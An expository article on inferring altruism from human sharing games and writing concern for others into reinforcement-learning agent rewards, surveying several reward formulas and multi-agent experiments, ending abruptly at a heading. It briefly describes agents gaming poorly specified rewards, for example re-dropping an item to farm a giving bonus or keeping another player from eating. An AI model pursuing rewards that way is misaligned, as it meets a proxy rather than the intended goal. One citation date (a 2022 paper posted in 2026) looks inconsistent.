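# Learning altruism from how people play resource-sharing games, and writing it into an agent's reward

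## What can be inferred from watching people share

Economists and psychologists use simple sharing games to measure how much people care about one another. A few machine learning groups now also use these games to design rewards for artificial agents. They record people sharing money, tiles or food, estimate how much each player cares what happens to the other, and write that estimate into an agent's reward, which is the number the agent tries to accumulate. The agent could then acquire some concern for others without a programmer having to decide how much concern is right. This approach depends on inferring what players wanted from what they did, which is less reliable than it seems.

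*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an online cooking game in which two chefs work in adjoining kitchens and keep separate scores. Three onions make a soup, a delivered soup earns 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has a long walk to fetch them. A "cooperation bridge" joins the kitchens, and the left-hand chef can leave an onion there for the other chef instead of putting it in her own pot. This spares the right-hand chef the walk but takes time that the left-hand chef could have spent making soup. Of the onions that players delivered in the first round, about one in six went to the bridge.

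At least seven motives would put an onion there:

- She cares how the other chef does, for that chef's own sake. This is an other-regarding preference.
- She dislikes the gap between them. Hers is the easier kitchen and both scores are on the screen, so a player with inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal outcomes, whether one is ahead or behind) has a reason to close it.
- She enjoys giving. Economists call this satisfaction warm glow, and it comes from the act itself, whatever the onion does for the recipient.
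- She hopes for a favour in return, or is repaying one.
- She wants to look generous, to the other player or to the experimenters.
- She is doing as asked. The other chef was in fact a program, which flashed an exclamation mark whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed.
- She has misunderstood. She may take the bridge for a step in the recipe, or think that the two scores add up to one.

The experiment offers some evidence about why players share. Players switched sides for the second round, and those whose partners helped them in that round shared more in the third round than in the first, while those who got no help hardly changed. Repayment therefore seems to affect sharing, though it cannot explain the first round, when nobody had yet received anything. The data offer little evidence about other motives. Oliveira and colleagues paid each player a flat two dollars regardless of how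 many soups they delivered, so giving away an onion lost a player points but no money. They also acknowledge that they measured behaviour without examining beliefs or intentions.

Concern for reputation and pressure from being asked are plausible alternatives to altruism as explanations for sharing. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of the economic evidence, describes an experiment by Rege and Telle in which people put money towards a common fund. On average, they contributed 34 per cent of the available money when the envelopes stayed sealed, and 68 per cent when each person had to open the envelope in front of the group and write the sum on a blackboard. In a field experiment by DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, flyers told some households when a charity collector would call. Fewer of those households opened the door, and total donations fell, so some doorstep giving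 apparently comes from people who would rather not have been asked.

### Altruistic behaviour and other-regarding preference

"Altruism" can mean either a motive or an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the usual sense as a motive: a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. It also records a broader use that covers any behaviour that benefits others, such as a mother bear defending her cubs, regardless of why she does it. Experimenters mostly need the broader use, because they can observe acts but not motives. Here, altruistic behaviour means an act that benefits another and involves some sacrifice by the actor, whatever the motive. Other-regarding preference means a motive in which another person's outcome matters to the actor for its own sake.

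Sacrifice and concern for others can occur separately. Someone who returns a borrowed book on time because she promised to acts from a moral motive, but not from concern for the lender. A sick man who phones the box office so that a stranger can use his theatre ticket may be acting purely from concern, but he gives up nothing, so a game that detects concern only through sacrifice would miss it. Motives can also mix. A driver who slows down near children may both care about them and fear prosecution, so for the onion it makes sense to ask how much each motive contributed.

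The motive for sharing interests psychologists studying people, but it also matters to someone building an agent because it affects what the agent will do next. Suppose three agents share onions at the same rate in the kitchen, but the first is rewarded for the other chef's score, the second for favours it expects in return, and the third for approval from onlookers. No test in that kitchen could distinguish them. In a last round with a partner they will not meet again, the second would stop sharing. If the scoreboard and onlookers were also removed, the third would stop too.

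### Four standard games

Experimenters can design games that rule out some motives for giving. If players meet only once, anonymously, and play for real money, neither the hope of a returned favour nor a reputation among the players can explain a gift. Fehr and Charness describe a family of such games, four of which recur throughout the literature on altruism.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a passive recipient. The average gift is typically around 20 per cent of the sum, whereas a purely self-interested player would keep everything.

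In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many reject uneven ones. Proposers, who often expect this, offer roughly 40 per cent.

In the trust game, two players start with equal sums. The first may send money to the second, the experimenter multiplies whatever is sent, and the second decides how much to send back. Many second players return some money, though nothing obliges them to.

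The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players has an endowment E and puts some amount c into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides it equally. Player i then earns

payoff of i = E − cᵢ + (m/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

With four players, 20 tokens each and m = 1.6, each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, including the one who contributed it. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96, so the three contributors earn 24 each and the fourth earns 20 + 24 = 44. Whatever the others do, contributing a token leaves a player 0.6 tokens worse off and gives the other three 1.2 tokens in total. A player who valued each token the others received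 half as much as one of her own would therefore be indifferent between contributing a token and keeping it.

Even in these simple games, an observer cannot infer preferences directly from behaviour. A gift in the dictator game suggests that the giver values the other player's payoff, while a rejection in the ultimatum game destroys the other player's payoff at a cost to oneself. Fehr and Charness report that the same people are willing to do both, which neither simple altruism nor simple spite can explain. Selfish-looking behaviour can also mislead. When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, they accept splits that a lone responder would often refuse. Their preferences need not have changed, because rejecting an insulting offer achieves nothing if another responder accepts it.

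### From rewards to choices, and back

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that accumulate reward. A state describes the situation, including where the two chefs stand, what they hold, and what is in the pots. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as taking a step or putting down an onion. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

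Most useful actions earn no immediate reward. For example, picking up an onion scores no points, but the soup made with it does some steps later. Learning methods therefore work with the value of an action, usually written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the expected reward from everything that follows, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. If the factor is 0.9 per step and a 10-point soup is five steps away, the soup adds 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, to the value of the first action towards it.

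Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour. A common simplification is to build the reward from reward features, which are measurable properties of a situation such as "the other player has an onion", each multiplied by a weight. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) call this the canonical approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*. Many algorithms guess the weights, compute the policy that those weights would produce, compare it with what people did, adjust the weights and repeat.

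Imitation learning is simpler than inferring a reward function because it fits a rule from situations to actions without inferring what anyone wanted. The rule often works well in situations that the demonstrations covered densely, but it offers little guidance once the onion store moves to the other wall, because "turn left, then pick up" no longer leads to an onion. An agent with a reward function can work out a new route. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point for economics, where the aim is to predict behaviour under a policy that nobody has yet tried. They also cite what they believe to be the largest published use of IRL, in which Google Maps inferred the preferences of drivers and other travellers from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

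To get from behaviour to reward, the observer must assume something about how people choose. If they always took the best action, one odd move would refute every sensible reward function. The usual assumption is softer. People take better actions more often, and the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/σ) over all available actions b.

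The number σ sets the amount of noise in a player's choices. When σ = 1 and there are two actions, a player picks the lower-valued one 27 per cent of the time if its value is one unit lower, and 5 per cent of the time if it is three units lower. As σ shrinks towards zero, the player comes to pick the higher-valued action every time, and as σ grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. The noise in this noisy-choice rule (also called softmax, or Boltzmann rationality) may represent players' mistakes or, as economists tend to put it, passing inclinations that the observer cannot see.

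The rule is convenient but sometimes wrong in ways that matter for sharing. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) warns that it gives too much probability to near-duplicate actions. If a player shares 27 per cent of the time and a designer adds a second bridge square just like the first, the rule predicts 42 per cent, although the player's preferences have not changed. The rule also leaves out what players believe and how far ahead they plan. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) study language models rather than people. They point out that cooperation may come from concern, calculated reciprocity or false beliefs about the opponent, and that apparent selfishness may come from short-sighted planning. They estimate some of these features of decision-making together with preferences, so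 that a planning error is less likely to be mistaken for greed.

### Many rewards, one set of choices

Suppose a player holding an onion can either cook it or share it, and nothing later in the game depends on her choice. She shares 27 per cent of the time. With σ = 1, the noisy-choice rule implies only that cooking is worth one unit more to her than sharing. Rewards of 3 for cooking and 2 for sharing fit, as do 103 and 102, or 0 and −1. If σ is 10, rewards of 30 and 20 also fit, because choices reveal only the ratio of the reward difference to the noise. Observing more of these choices would measure the frequency of sharing more precisely, but one frequency cannot determine two unknown rewards.

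This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even an unlimited amount of the available data could not single out one reward function. Some of these failures are harmless. Adding 100 to every reward changes no decision in this kitchen or any other, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a unique answer is often unnecessary, since all the remaining candidates may lead to the same outcome in a given application.

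The player's motives for sharing an onion are harder to infer, because different reward functions can give sharing the same value. Suppose cooking is worth 3 to the player herself and an onion is worth 4 to the other chef. Three invented reward functions all give sharing a reward of 2. The first rewards the player with half of whatever the other chef gains, the second gives a flat 2 for the act of giving, and the third gives 2 for answering a call for help. The table shows how often each would lead the player to share if the kitchen changed.

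| Sharing is rewarded for | Original kitchen | Onion worth twice as much to the other chef | Other chef's pot already full | No call for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the other chef's gain | 27% | 73% | 5% | 27% |
| The act of giving | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Answering a call | 27% | 27% | 27% | 5% |

The agents do not differ in the first column, but in the third, the agent built on warm glow keeps leaving onions for a chef who doesn't need them.

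The figure of 2 for sharing depends on the assumption that cooking is worth 3. If the player, on flat pay, cares little about soup and values cooking at only 1, the same 27 per cent implies that sharing is worth 0 to her and that all of her generosity is noise. Rawat and Rust call fixing one action's reward in advance "far from innocuous" because the model can fit the choices perfectly while the estimated rewards are wrong.

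Longer games add further ambiguity. One can assign any number to each state, then add to each action's reward the discounted number of the state it leads to and subtract the number of the state it leaves. Over a whole run of play, these extras cancel except for the starting state's, which no action can alter, so the policy stays the same. If the transitions change, the extras no longer cancel, and two reward functions that produced the same policy can lead to different actions. An extreme case, which appears both in Rawat and Rust and in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), uses the logarithm of each observed choice probability as the reward. For the onion, this gives −0.31 for cooking and −1.31 for sharing. This reward fits the observed choices perfectly but doesn't explain them, and an agent that pursues it is only copying those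 choices.

Varying the situations helps more than collecting more data. A theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing two agents with the same reward function under sufficiently different transitions or discount factors can determine that function up to a harmless constant. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, get a similar benefit by moving simulated players between groups of partners. But variety can only separate motives that the reward function can represent. The features that Oliveira and colleagues gave their algorithm include whether an onion is on the bridge and whether the other chef holds one, but not whether the other chef has just called for help with an exclamation mark. The learned reward therefore has to account for any sharing prompted by that call in some other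 way, quite possibly by placing value on the other chef having an onion.

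## Ways to write concern for others as a reward

Before an algorithm can infer how much a player cares about others, someone has to choose the reward terms that express that concern. Researchers have proposed several, and these often agree on simple cases. Suppose a player chooses between (8,8) and (10,2), where the first number is her payoff and the second is the other player's. Choosing (8,8) gives her 2 less and the other player 6 more. She might choose it because she values the other player's payoff, because she dislikes being so far ahead, or because she enjoys giving. Each motive has its own formula, and the formulas differ in what an agent must observe to use them.

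### A weight on the other player's payoff

The simplest formula multiplies the other player's payoff by an altruism weight w and adds it to her own:

reward = own payoff + w × other's payoff.

With w = 0.4, (8,8) is worth 8 + 3.2 = 11.2 and (10,2) is worth 10 + 0.8 = 10.8, so she takes (8,8). Any weight above one third leads to the same choice, so seeing her take (8,8) once shows only that her weight is at least one third. A negative weight describes a player who would give up some of their own payoff to make the other worse off. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a version of this weight for groups. To compute the reward, an agent has to know how each option changes the other player's payoff, in units it can compare with its own.

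A constant weight implies extreme behaviour when the other player receives one unit for each unit the dictator gives. A dictator with a weight of 0.4 keeps everything, because a unit is worth 1 to her if she keeps it and only 0.4 if she gives it away. A dictator with a weight above 1 gives everything away. Many real gifts fall between these extremes, and curved formulas, such as the one Andreoni and Miller fitted to dictator-game choices, allow for them.

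Psychologists often express the same trade-off as an angle φ, called social value orientation:

reward = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff.

At 0 degrees the player counts only her own payoff, at 45 degrees she counts both equally, and at 90 degrees she counts only the other player's. At −45 degrees she maximises her lead over the other player. Dividing the formula by cos φ gives the linear one with w = tan φ, so a weight of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 21.8 degrees and the two rank all outcomes identically. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a test that measures a person's angle from a few choices between ways of dividing a payoff. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) give the example of a respondent whose six choices yield an angle of 22.8 degrees, equivalent to a weight of 0.42.

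The angle can describe a player who cares only about the other player, which no finite weight can. The choice of formula also affects the estimate of noise in a player's choices. At 80 degrees, the equivalent weight is 5.7, and every difference in reward is 5.8 times as large under the linear formula as under the angle formula. Under the noisy-choice rule, a linear fit would therefore need 5.8 times as much noise to predict the same choices.

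In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues estimated the angle from recordings of 92 highway merges by finding the value that best predicted each driver's path. Updating the angle during the merge cut the squared error in predicted positions by 25 per cent compared with a model in which drivers treated other cars as moving obstacles. By these estimates, merging drivers were more competitive than the others.

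### Dislike of unequal outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a formula for inequity aversion in which the player loses something whenever payoffs differ:

reward = own payoff − α × (how far she is behind) − β × (how far she is ahead).

Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, (8,8) is worth 8 to her, because there is no gap, and (10,2) is worth 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 7.6. She chooses (8,8), as she would with an altruism weight of 0.4.

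Rearranging the formula explains the agreement. When she is ahead, it equals 0.7 × own payoff + 0.3 × other's payoff, an altruism weight of about 0.43. When she is behind, it equals 1.5 × own payoff − 0.5 × other's payoff, a weight of about −0.33. Neither (8,8) nor (10,2) puts her behind, so the negative weight never applies.

Replacing (8,8) with (8,14) distinguishes the two motives. She still gives up 2, but the other player now gains 12. With an altruism weight of 0.4, (8,14) is worth 13.6 to her and (10,2) is worth 10.8, so she prefers the sacrifice more strongly than before. With inequity aversion, (8,14) is worth 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5, so she keeps (10,2).

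Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, she would throw a dollar away just to narrow her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 0.5 who is behind would pay a dollar to reduce the leading player's payoff by $3, and one with α = 4 would pay a dollar to reduce it by only $1.25.

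That willingness to pay can explain rejections in the ultimatum game. If a proposer offers 2 out of 10, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to a responder with α = 0.5, and rejecting is worth 0. She rejects any offer below 2.5. A player with a positive altruism weight would never reject an offer, since rejection leaves both players with less. Inequity aversion does worse in the dictator game, where it predicts that a player with β above 0.5 gives exactly half and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some people's dislike of being ahead does not seem to be linear. In larger groups, their formula averages the gaps between the player and each of the others, and leaves out gaps among the others.

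An agent with this reward needs to know how much each player already has, as well as what each option would change. Suppose the other player had 10 units before the choice. The options become (8,18) and (10,12), which are worth 3 and 9 under inequity aversion, so the player who took (8,8) now prefers the option that gives her more. Under the linear formula, the extra 10 units add the same amount to the value of both options, so they don't affect the choice. Someone who builds inequity aversion into an agent must therefore decide whether to compare payoffs from a single choice, a whole game or a lifetime.

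### Total welfare and the worst-off

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), suspected that experiments had exaggerated people's dislike of inequality. In the ultimatum game, for instance, rejecting a low offer removes a gap in payoffs, but it also punishes a proposer who has been mean. They proposed a formula that combines self-interest with the total payoff and the payoff of whoever has least:

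reward = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × smallest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff].

The parameter λ sets how much she cares about the common good, and δ sets how much of that concern goes to the worst-off player. With λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, (8,8) is worth 4.8 + 0.4 × (4 + 8) = 9.6 to her, while (10,2) is worth 6 + 0.4 × (1 + 6) = 8.8. She therefore takes (8,8) over (10,2), and she would also take (8,14), which is worth 10.8.

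Under this formula, a player gives less weight to the other player's payoff when the other player is ahead, but the weight is never negative. With these parameters, the equivalent altruism weight is 0.5 when the Charness–Rabin player is ahead and 0.2 when she is behind. A choice between (7,15) and (8,12) would distinguish her from someone with a constant weight of 0.4. She would choose (8,12), while the other person would choose (7,15), giving up 1 so that the richer player could gain 3.

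Charness and Rabin tested these ideas on 467 participants in 29 short games. About half gave up a small amount to produce a large total gain even when this increased inequality, as in choosing (8,14). Few paid to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff. These results favour concern for total welfare over inequity aversion, at least in games where no player has wronged another.

One of Charness and Rabin's games suggests that any formula based only on final payoffs misses how people respond to each other's earlier behaviour. A player chose between (400,750) and (400,400), so she could equalise payoffs at no cost to herself. In a session with just 36 participants, 30 per cent chose (400,400) when the other player had made no earlier move, or an unkind one. Only 6 per cent did when the other player had first passed up an outcome that would have left the chooser with nothing. A reward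 computed from final payoffs could not produce this difference, because the options were identical in each case. Charness and Rabin's fuller model does not produce it either, because it lowers the weight on the other player's payoff after that player has misbehaved but does not raise it after a kindness. To respond to kindness or misbehaviour, an agent would have to remember what the other player did and judge whether it was fair or kind.

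### Rewarding the act or its result

Warm glow calls for a different term, a fixed bonus b whenever the player gives:

reward = own payoff + b if she gives, and own payoff alone if she does not.

With b = 2.5, (8,8) is worth 10.5 against 10 for (10,2), so this player also takes (8,8). She would take (8,14) over (10,2) too, since it is also worth 10.5 to her. She even chooses (8,2) over (10,2), giving up 2 units although the other player gains nothing. A player with an altruism weight of 0.4 would keep (10,2), which is worth 10.8 to her against 8.8 for (8,2). The inequity-averse player would also keep (10,2), which is worth 7.6 to her against 6.2.

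A person who enjoys giving might well refuse (8,2) too, because she would not regard it as a gift. An agent has only the definition of a gift that its designer supplies. If the definition is "puts an item where the other player can take it", the agent can earn the bonus repeatedly by taking the item back and putting it down again. The bonus's only advantage is that it needs no information about the other player.

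A designer can instead attach a weight to a particular event or state of the game, as Oliveira and colleagues do with their onion features. In the running example, the feature might be "the other player has at least 5", with a weight of 2.5. The reward is then 10.5 for both (8,8) and (8,14), and 8 for (8,2), so the player makes the same three choices as someone with an altruism weight of 0.4, but she doesn't care whether the other player gets 8 or 14. Rewarding a state carries a further risk, because the agent earns the reward for as long as the state lasts. An agent rewarded at each step while another player holds food earns the most if that player never eats.

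The table gives each outcome's value under the six terms. In each row, the player chooses an outcome over (10,2) if its value is higher than the value in the (10,2) column.

| Term | (8,8) | (8,14) | (8,2) | (10,2) | What the agent must observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight of 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.6 | 8.8 | 10.8 | Changes in the other's payoff |
| Social value orientation of 21.8° | 10.4 | 12.6 | 8.2 | 10.0 | Changes in the other's payoff |
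| Inequity aversion, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.6 | How much each player has |
| Total and worst-off, λ = 0.4, δ = 0.5 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 8.8 | How much each player has |
| Giving bonus of 2.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 | Its own act |
| "Other has at least 5", weight 2.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 | Whether the state holds |

### Helping without knowing the other's goals

An agent may know neither the other player's payoff nor which events matter to her. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, proposed rewarding a helper for widening another agent's choices. They call the other agent the leader, and they measure its choices in three ways:

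- Discrete choice is the number of different states that the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which is higher when there are more possible states and when their probabilities are more even.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

If the leader is equally likely to move to any of four squares, its discrete choice one step ahead is 4 and its entropic choice is 2 bits. Closing off two squares reduces these to 2 and 1 bit. If all four squares are open but the leader moves to one of them 97 per cent of the time, its discrete choice is still 4, but its entropic choice is only 0.24 bits. Entropic choice is therefore low both for a leader that strongly favours one of its available moves and for a leader that is trapped.

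The case for this reward is that having more options helps with most goals. Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that, under certain symmetry conditions, an action that leads to more possible futures is more likely to be the best one for a goal picked at random. That action may still be wrong for the leader's actual goal. The formula also can't rank (8,8) and (10,2) until someone specifies what the other player could do with 8 or 2 units.

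Franzmeyer and colleagues trained each leader, which was always a program, then froze its policy and trained helpers to widen its choices. In a small grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper held a door open by standing on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch. In another layout, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor and the leader needed no help. Helpers that measured choice over only a short horizon blocked the corridor's entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few places to go. Longer horizons removed the problem in this grid, but a designer who doesn't know the leader's goal will find it hard to tell how long the horizon needs to be.

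The method also worked in two larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand beside an apple at the same time to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers and protected it better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the measure of choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader. In both games, however, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy. They did not test whether the helpers could estimate that policy by watching the leader, as they would have to do with a stranger.

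### Populations with mixed social value orientations

Most games used to train agents last for hundreds of steps, and the agents earn their rewards at different times. Two such games, Cleanup and Harvest, recur in this research. In Cleanup, agents on a grid earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but waste collects in a nearby river and eventually stops apples from growing. Agents can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard and earn nothing for cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back only if there are other apples nearby, so agents that eat every apple they see soon run out. In both games, agents can also fire a beam, which makes them lose 1 and whoever it hits lose 50.

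An early study of these games, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a social value orientation, but not by adding up payoffs with a cosine and a sine. Each agent had a target angle and lost reward for missing it:

reward = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|.

The observed angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. It is 45 degrees for (8,8), 11.3 for (10,2) and 60.3 for (8,14). If an agent with a 45-degree target loses 0.1 for each degree of error, these outcomes are worth 8, 6.6 and 6.5 to it. The agent prefers (8,8) to (10,2) and, like an inequity-averse player, narrowly prefers (10,2) to (8,14). Under the cosine and sine formula, an agent at 45 degrees would strongly prefer (8,14). Two agents with the same stated orientation can therefore behave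 differently under the two formulas.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play episodes of 1,000 steps. In some populations, all agents shared a target of 0, 45 or 90 degrees. In others, the targets varied around an average between 15 and 75 degrees. The table gives the total reward and a measure of equality, where 1 means that all agents earned the same and 0 means that one agent earned everything. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches.

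| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45-degree target achieved almost nothing in Cleanup. This may be partly because the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so a group can meet the target when its members all earn equally little. When all agents had a 90-degree target, most worked for the others' benefit and a few specialised in eating apples, so total rewards were high but very unequally shared. In the mixed populations with an average target of 75 degrees, agents with higher targets cleaned more, and rewards were much more even.

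McKee and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity. But they did not train a uniform population at 75 degrees, so the milder target could account for some of the improvement. The comparisons among mixed populations offer only modest support for their explanation. In HarvestPatch, populations with a wider spread of targets had a higher median reward when the average target was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

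### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a conference paper posted online in July 2026, combine concern for the other agent with a dislike of inequality. For two agents with positive returns, their formula is

reward = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter a measures selfishness, and ρ measures tolerance of inequality. When ρ = 1, the formula is a plain weighted average. As ρ falls, the smaller payoff counts for more, and in the limit it is the only one that counts. With the values that Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the reward is 8 for (8,8), 11.9 for (8,14), 3.4 for (10,2) and 3.2 for (8,2). This agent therefore gives up 2 units to move from (10,2) to (8,8) or (8,14), but not to (8,2), where the other player gains nothing.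 Unlike an inequity-averse agent's reward, its reward rises when someone who is already ahead gains more.

Wei and colleagues applied the formula to the discounted sum of each agent's future rewards, so that an agent cleaning the river gets credit for apples it will eat later. They trained pairs of agents ten times on a hard version of Cleanup, in which cleaning failed half the time. Both agents became cleaners in nine of the ten runs, compared with two runs for inequity-averse pairs and none for pairs trained on their average reward, where one agent always cleaned while the other ate. Pairs trained with the combined formula earned 0.31 per step, against 0.18 with average reward and 0.14 with inequity aversion. On the normal version, both agents became cleaners in six of ten runs.

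On its own, making agents less selfish increased the total amount of cleaning, but at the extreme the work and the rewards became very unequal. Lowering ρ alone spread the cleaning and the apples more evenly but didn't much change the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, rewards were already fairly equal, and most of the improvement came from making agents less selfish.

Wei and colleagues chose a and ρ by trying different values in each game. In both games, the best value of a weighted the other agent's return more than twice as heavily as the agent's own, which is far more altruism than most people show. Values chosen this way make a pair of programs productive, but they don't measure how much anyone cares about a partner. The method also needs both agents' rewards, which are available in a simulation but not when one of the players is a person.

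### Agents that cannot see others' rewards

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tried to remove that requirement. During training, their agents see what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same prediction to the others. An agent that has earned 1 for eating an apple predicts that another agent earns 1 when it eats one. The agent keeps a running total of these estimates for each of the others, giving older ones less weight. It uses the totals in one of three terms: benevolence (a weight on the others' average), the cosine and sine form of social value orientation, or inequity aversion.

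Mohamed and colleagues tested two ways of using these terms. The first adds the term to the agent's reward. The second leaves the reward unchanged and uses the estimates to adjust how strongly the agent reinforces each action, so that it becomes more likely to repeat an action when the others are doing well. They compared both with agents that could see everyone's true rewards, and trained each version eight times.

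In a game called Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 each, for any agent at the door to earn 10. The best possible total is 17, when three agents lose 1 and two gain 10. Ordinary agents never learned to cooperate. Inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards, but the same three agents took the loss every time. When agents also had a record of who had done well in earlier episodes, they spread the losses and even the poorest agent had a net gain, but the total fell to about 13.

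The results from Clean Up, with five agents, show how much a total can hide:

| Agents in Clean Up | Total apples | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| No social term | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence, estimated rewards, adjusting reinforcement | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

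The benevolent agents that saw true rewards collected the most apples, but the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Benevolence rewards an agent when the others' average is high, however unevenly the work is divided. The inequity-averse agents in the last row collected about 12 per cent fewer apples but shared both the work and the apples almost evenly.

The agents in the last row also had a look-ahead, which the inequity-averse agents with true rewards lacked, so the comparison does not show that agents do better when they cannot see others' rewards. The look-ahead credits each of the other agents with the rewards it can expect to earn soon. Without it, eating an apple appears to put an agent well ahead of a neighbour working in the river, so agents with a strong dislike of being ahead give up eating. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled the harvest of the inequity-averse agents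 that used estimates. Its weakness showed when Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to a small part of the map. Agents then misjudged how well the others were placed, and cooperation based on inequity aversion collapsed.

In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents, benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657 apples, but a single agent took about 560 of them. Benevolent agents that used estimates to adjust reinforcement collected 416. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards averaged a total of −1,935 because some of them kept firing at one another, though totals varied enormously between runs. The α term rewards firing at an agent who is ahead, since the beam lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, which narrows the gap between them.

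Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents in Commons Harvest whose own rewards were rescaled, with no information about the other agents. These agents collected 302 apples, compared with 211 for ordinary agents, and their poorest member earned more than the poorest in any other group. Someone who saw only the apple counts might have concluded that these agents cared about one another.

Estimating others' rewards in this way works best when everyone wants the same things. Suppose each apple is worth 1 to the agent but 2 to the other player, whose payoffs of 8 and 2 in the running example come from four apples and one apple. The agent sees the options (8,8) and (10,2) as (8,4) and (10,1). With an altruism weight of 0.4, these are worth 9.6 and 10.4, so it chooses (10,2). If it had known what apples were worth to the other player, it would have chosen (8,8) with the same weight. When Mohamed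 and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up, the group still cooperated, but those two ate about as many apples as the rest. That was also true of agents that could see the true rewards.

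## Dictator games: giving when nothing can come back

The dictator game is the usual way to estimate the numbers in all of these formulas from people's behavior. An anonymous dictator who plays only once has no strategic reason to give, so her gift looks like a direct measure of how much she values the recipient's payoff.

Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments found that dictators gave away 28 per cent of the sum on average. About 36 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 17 per cent split the money equally, and 5 per cent gave all of it away. These figures don't show why dictators give. A dictator who gives half may want equal payoffs, or she may care only about the total payoff and be indifferent between all splits of a fixed sum.

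### Changing the price of a gift

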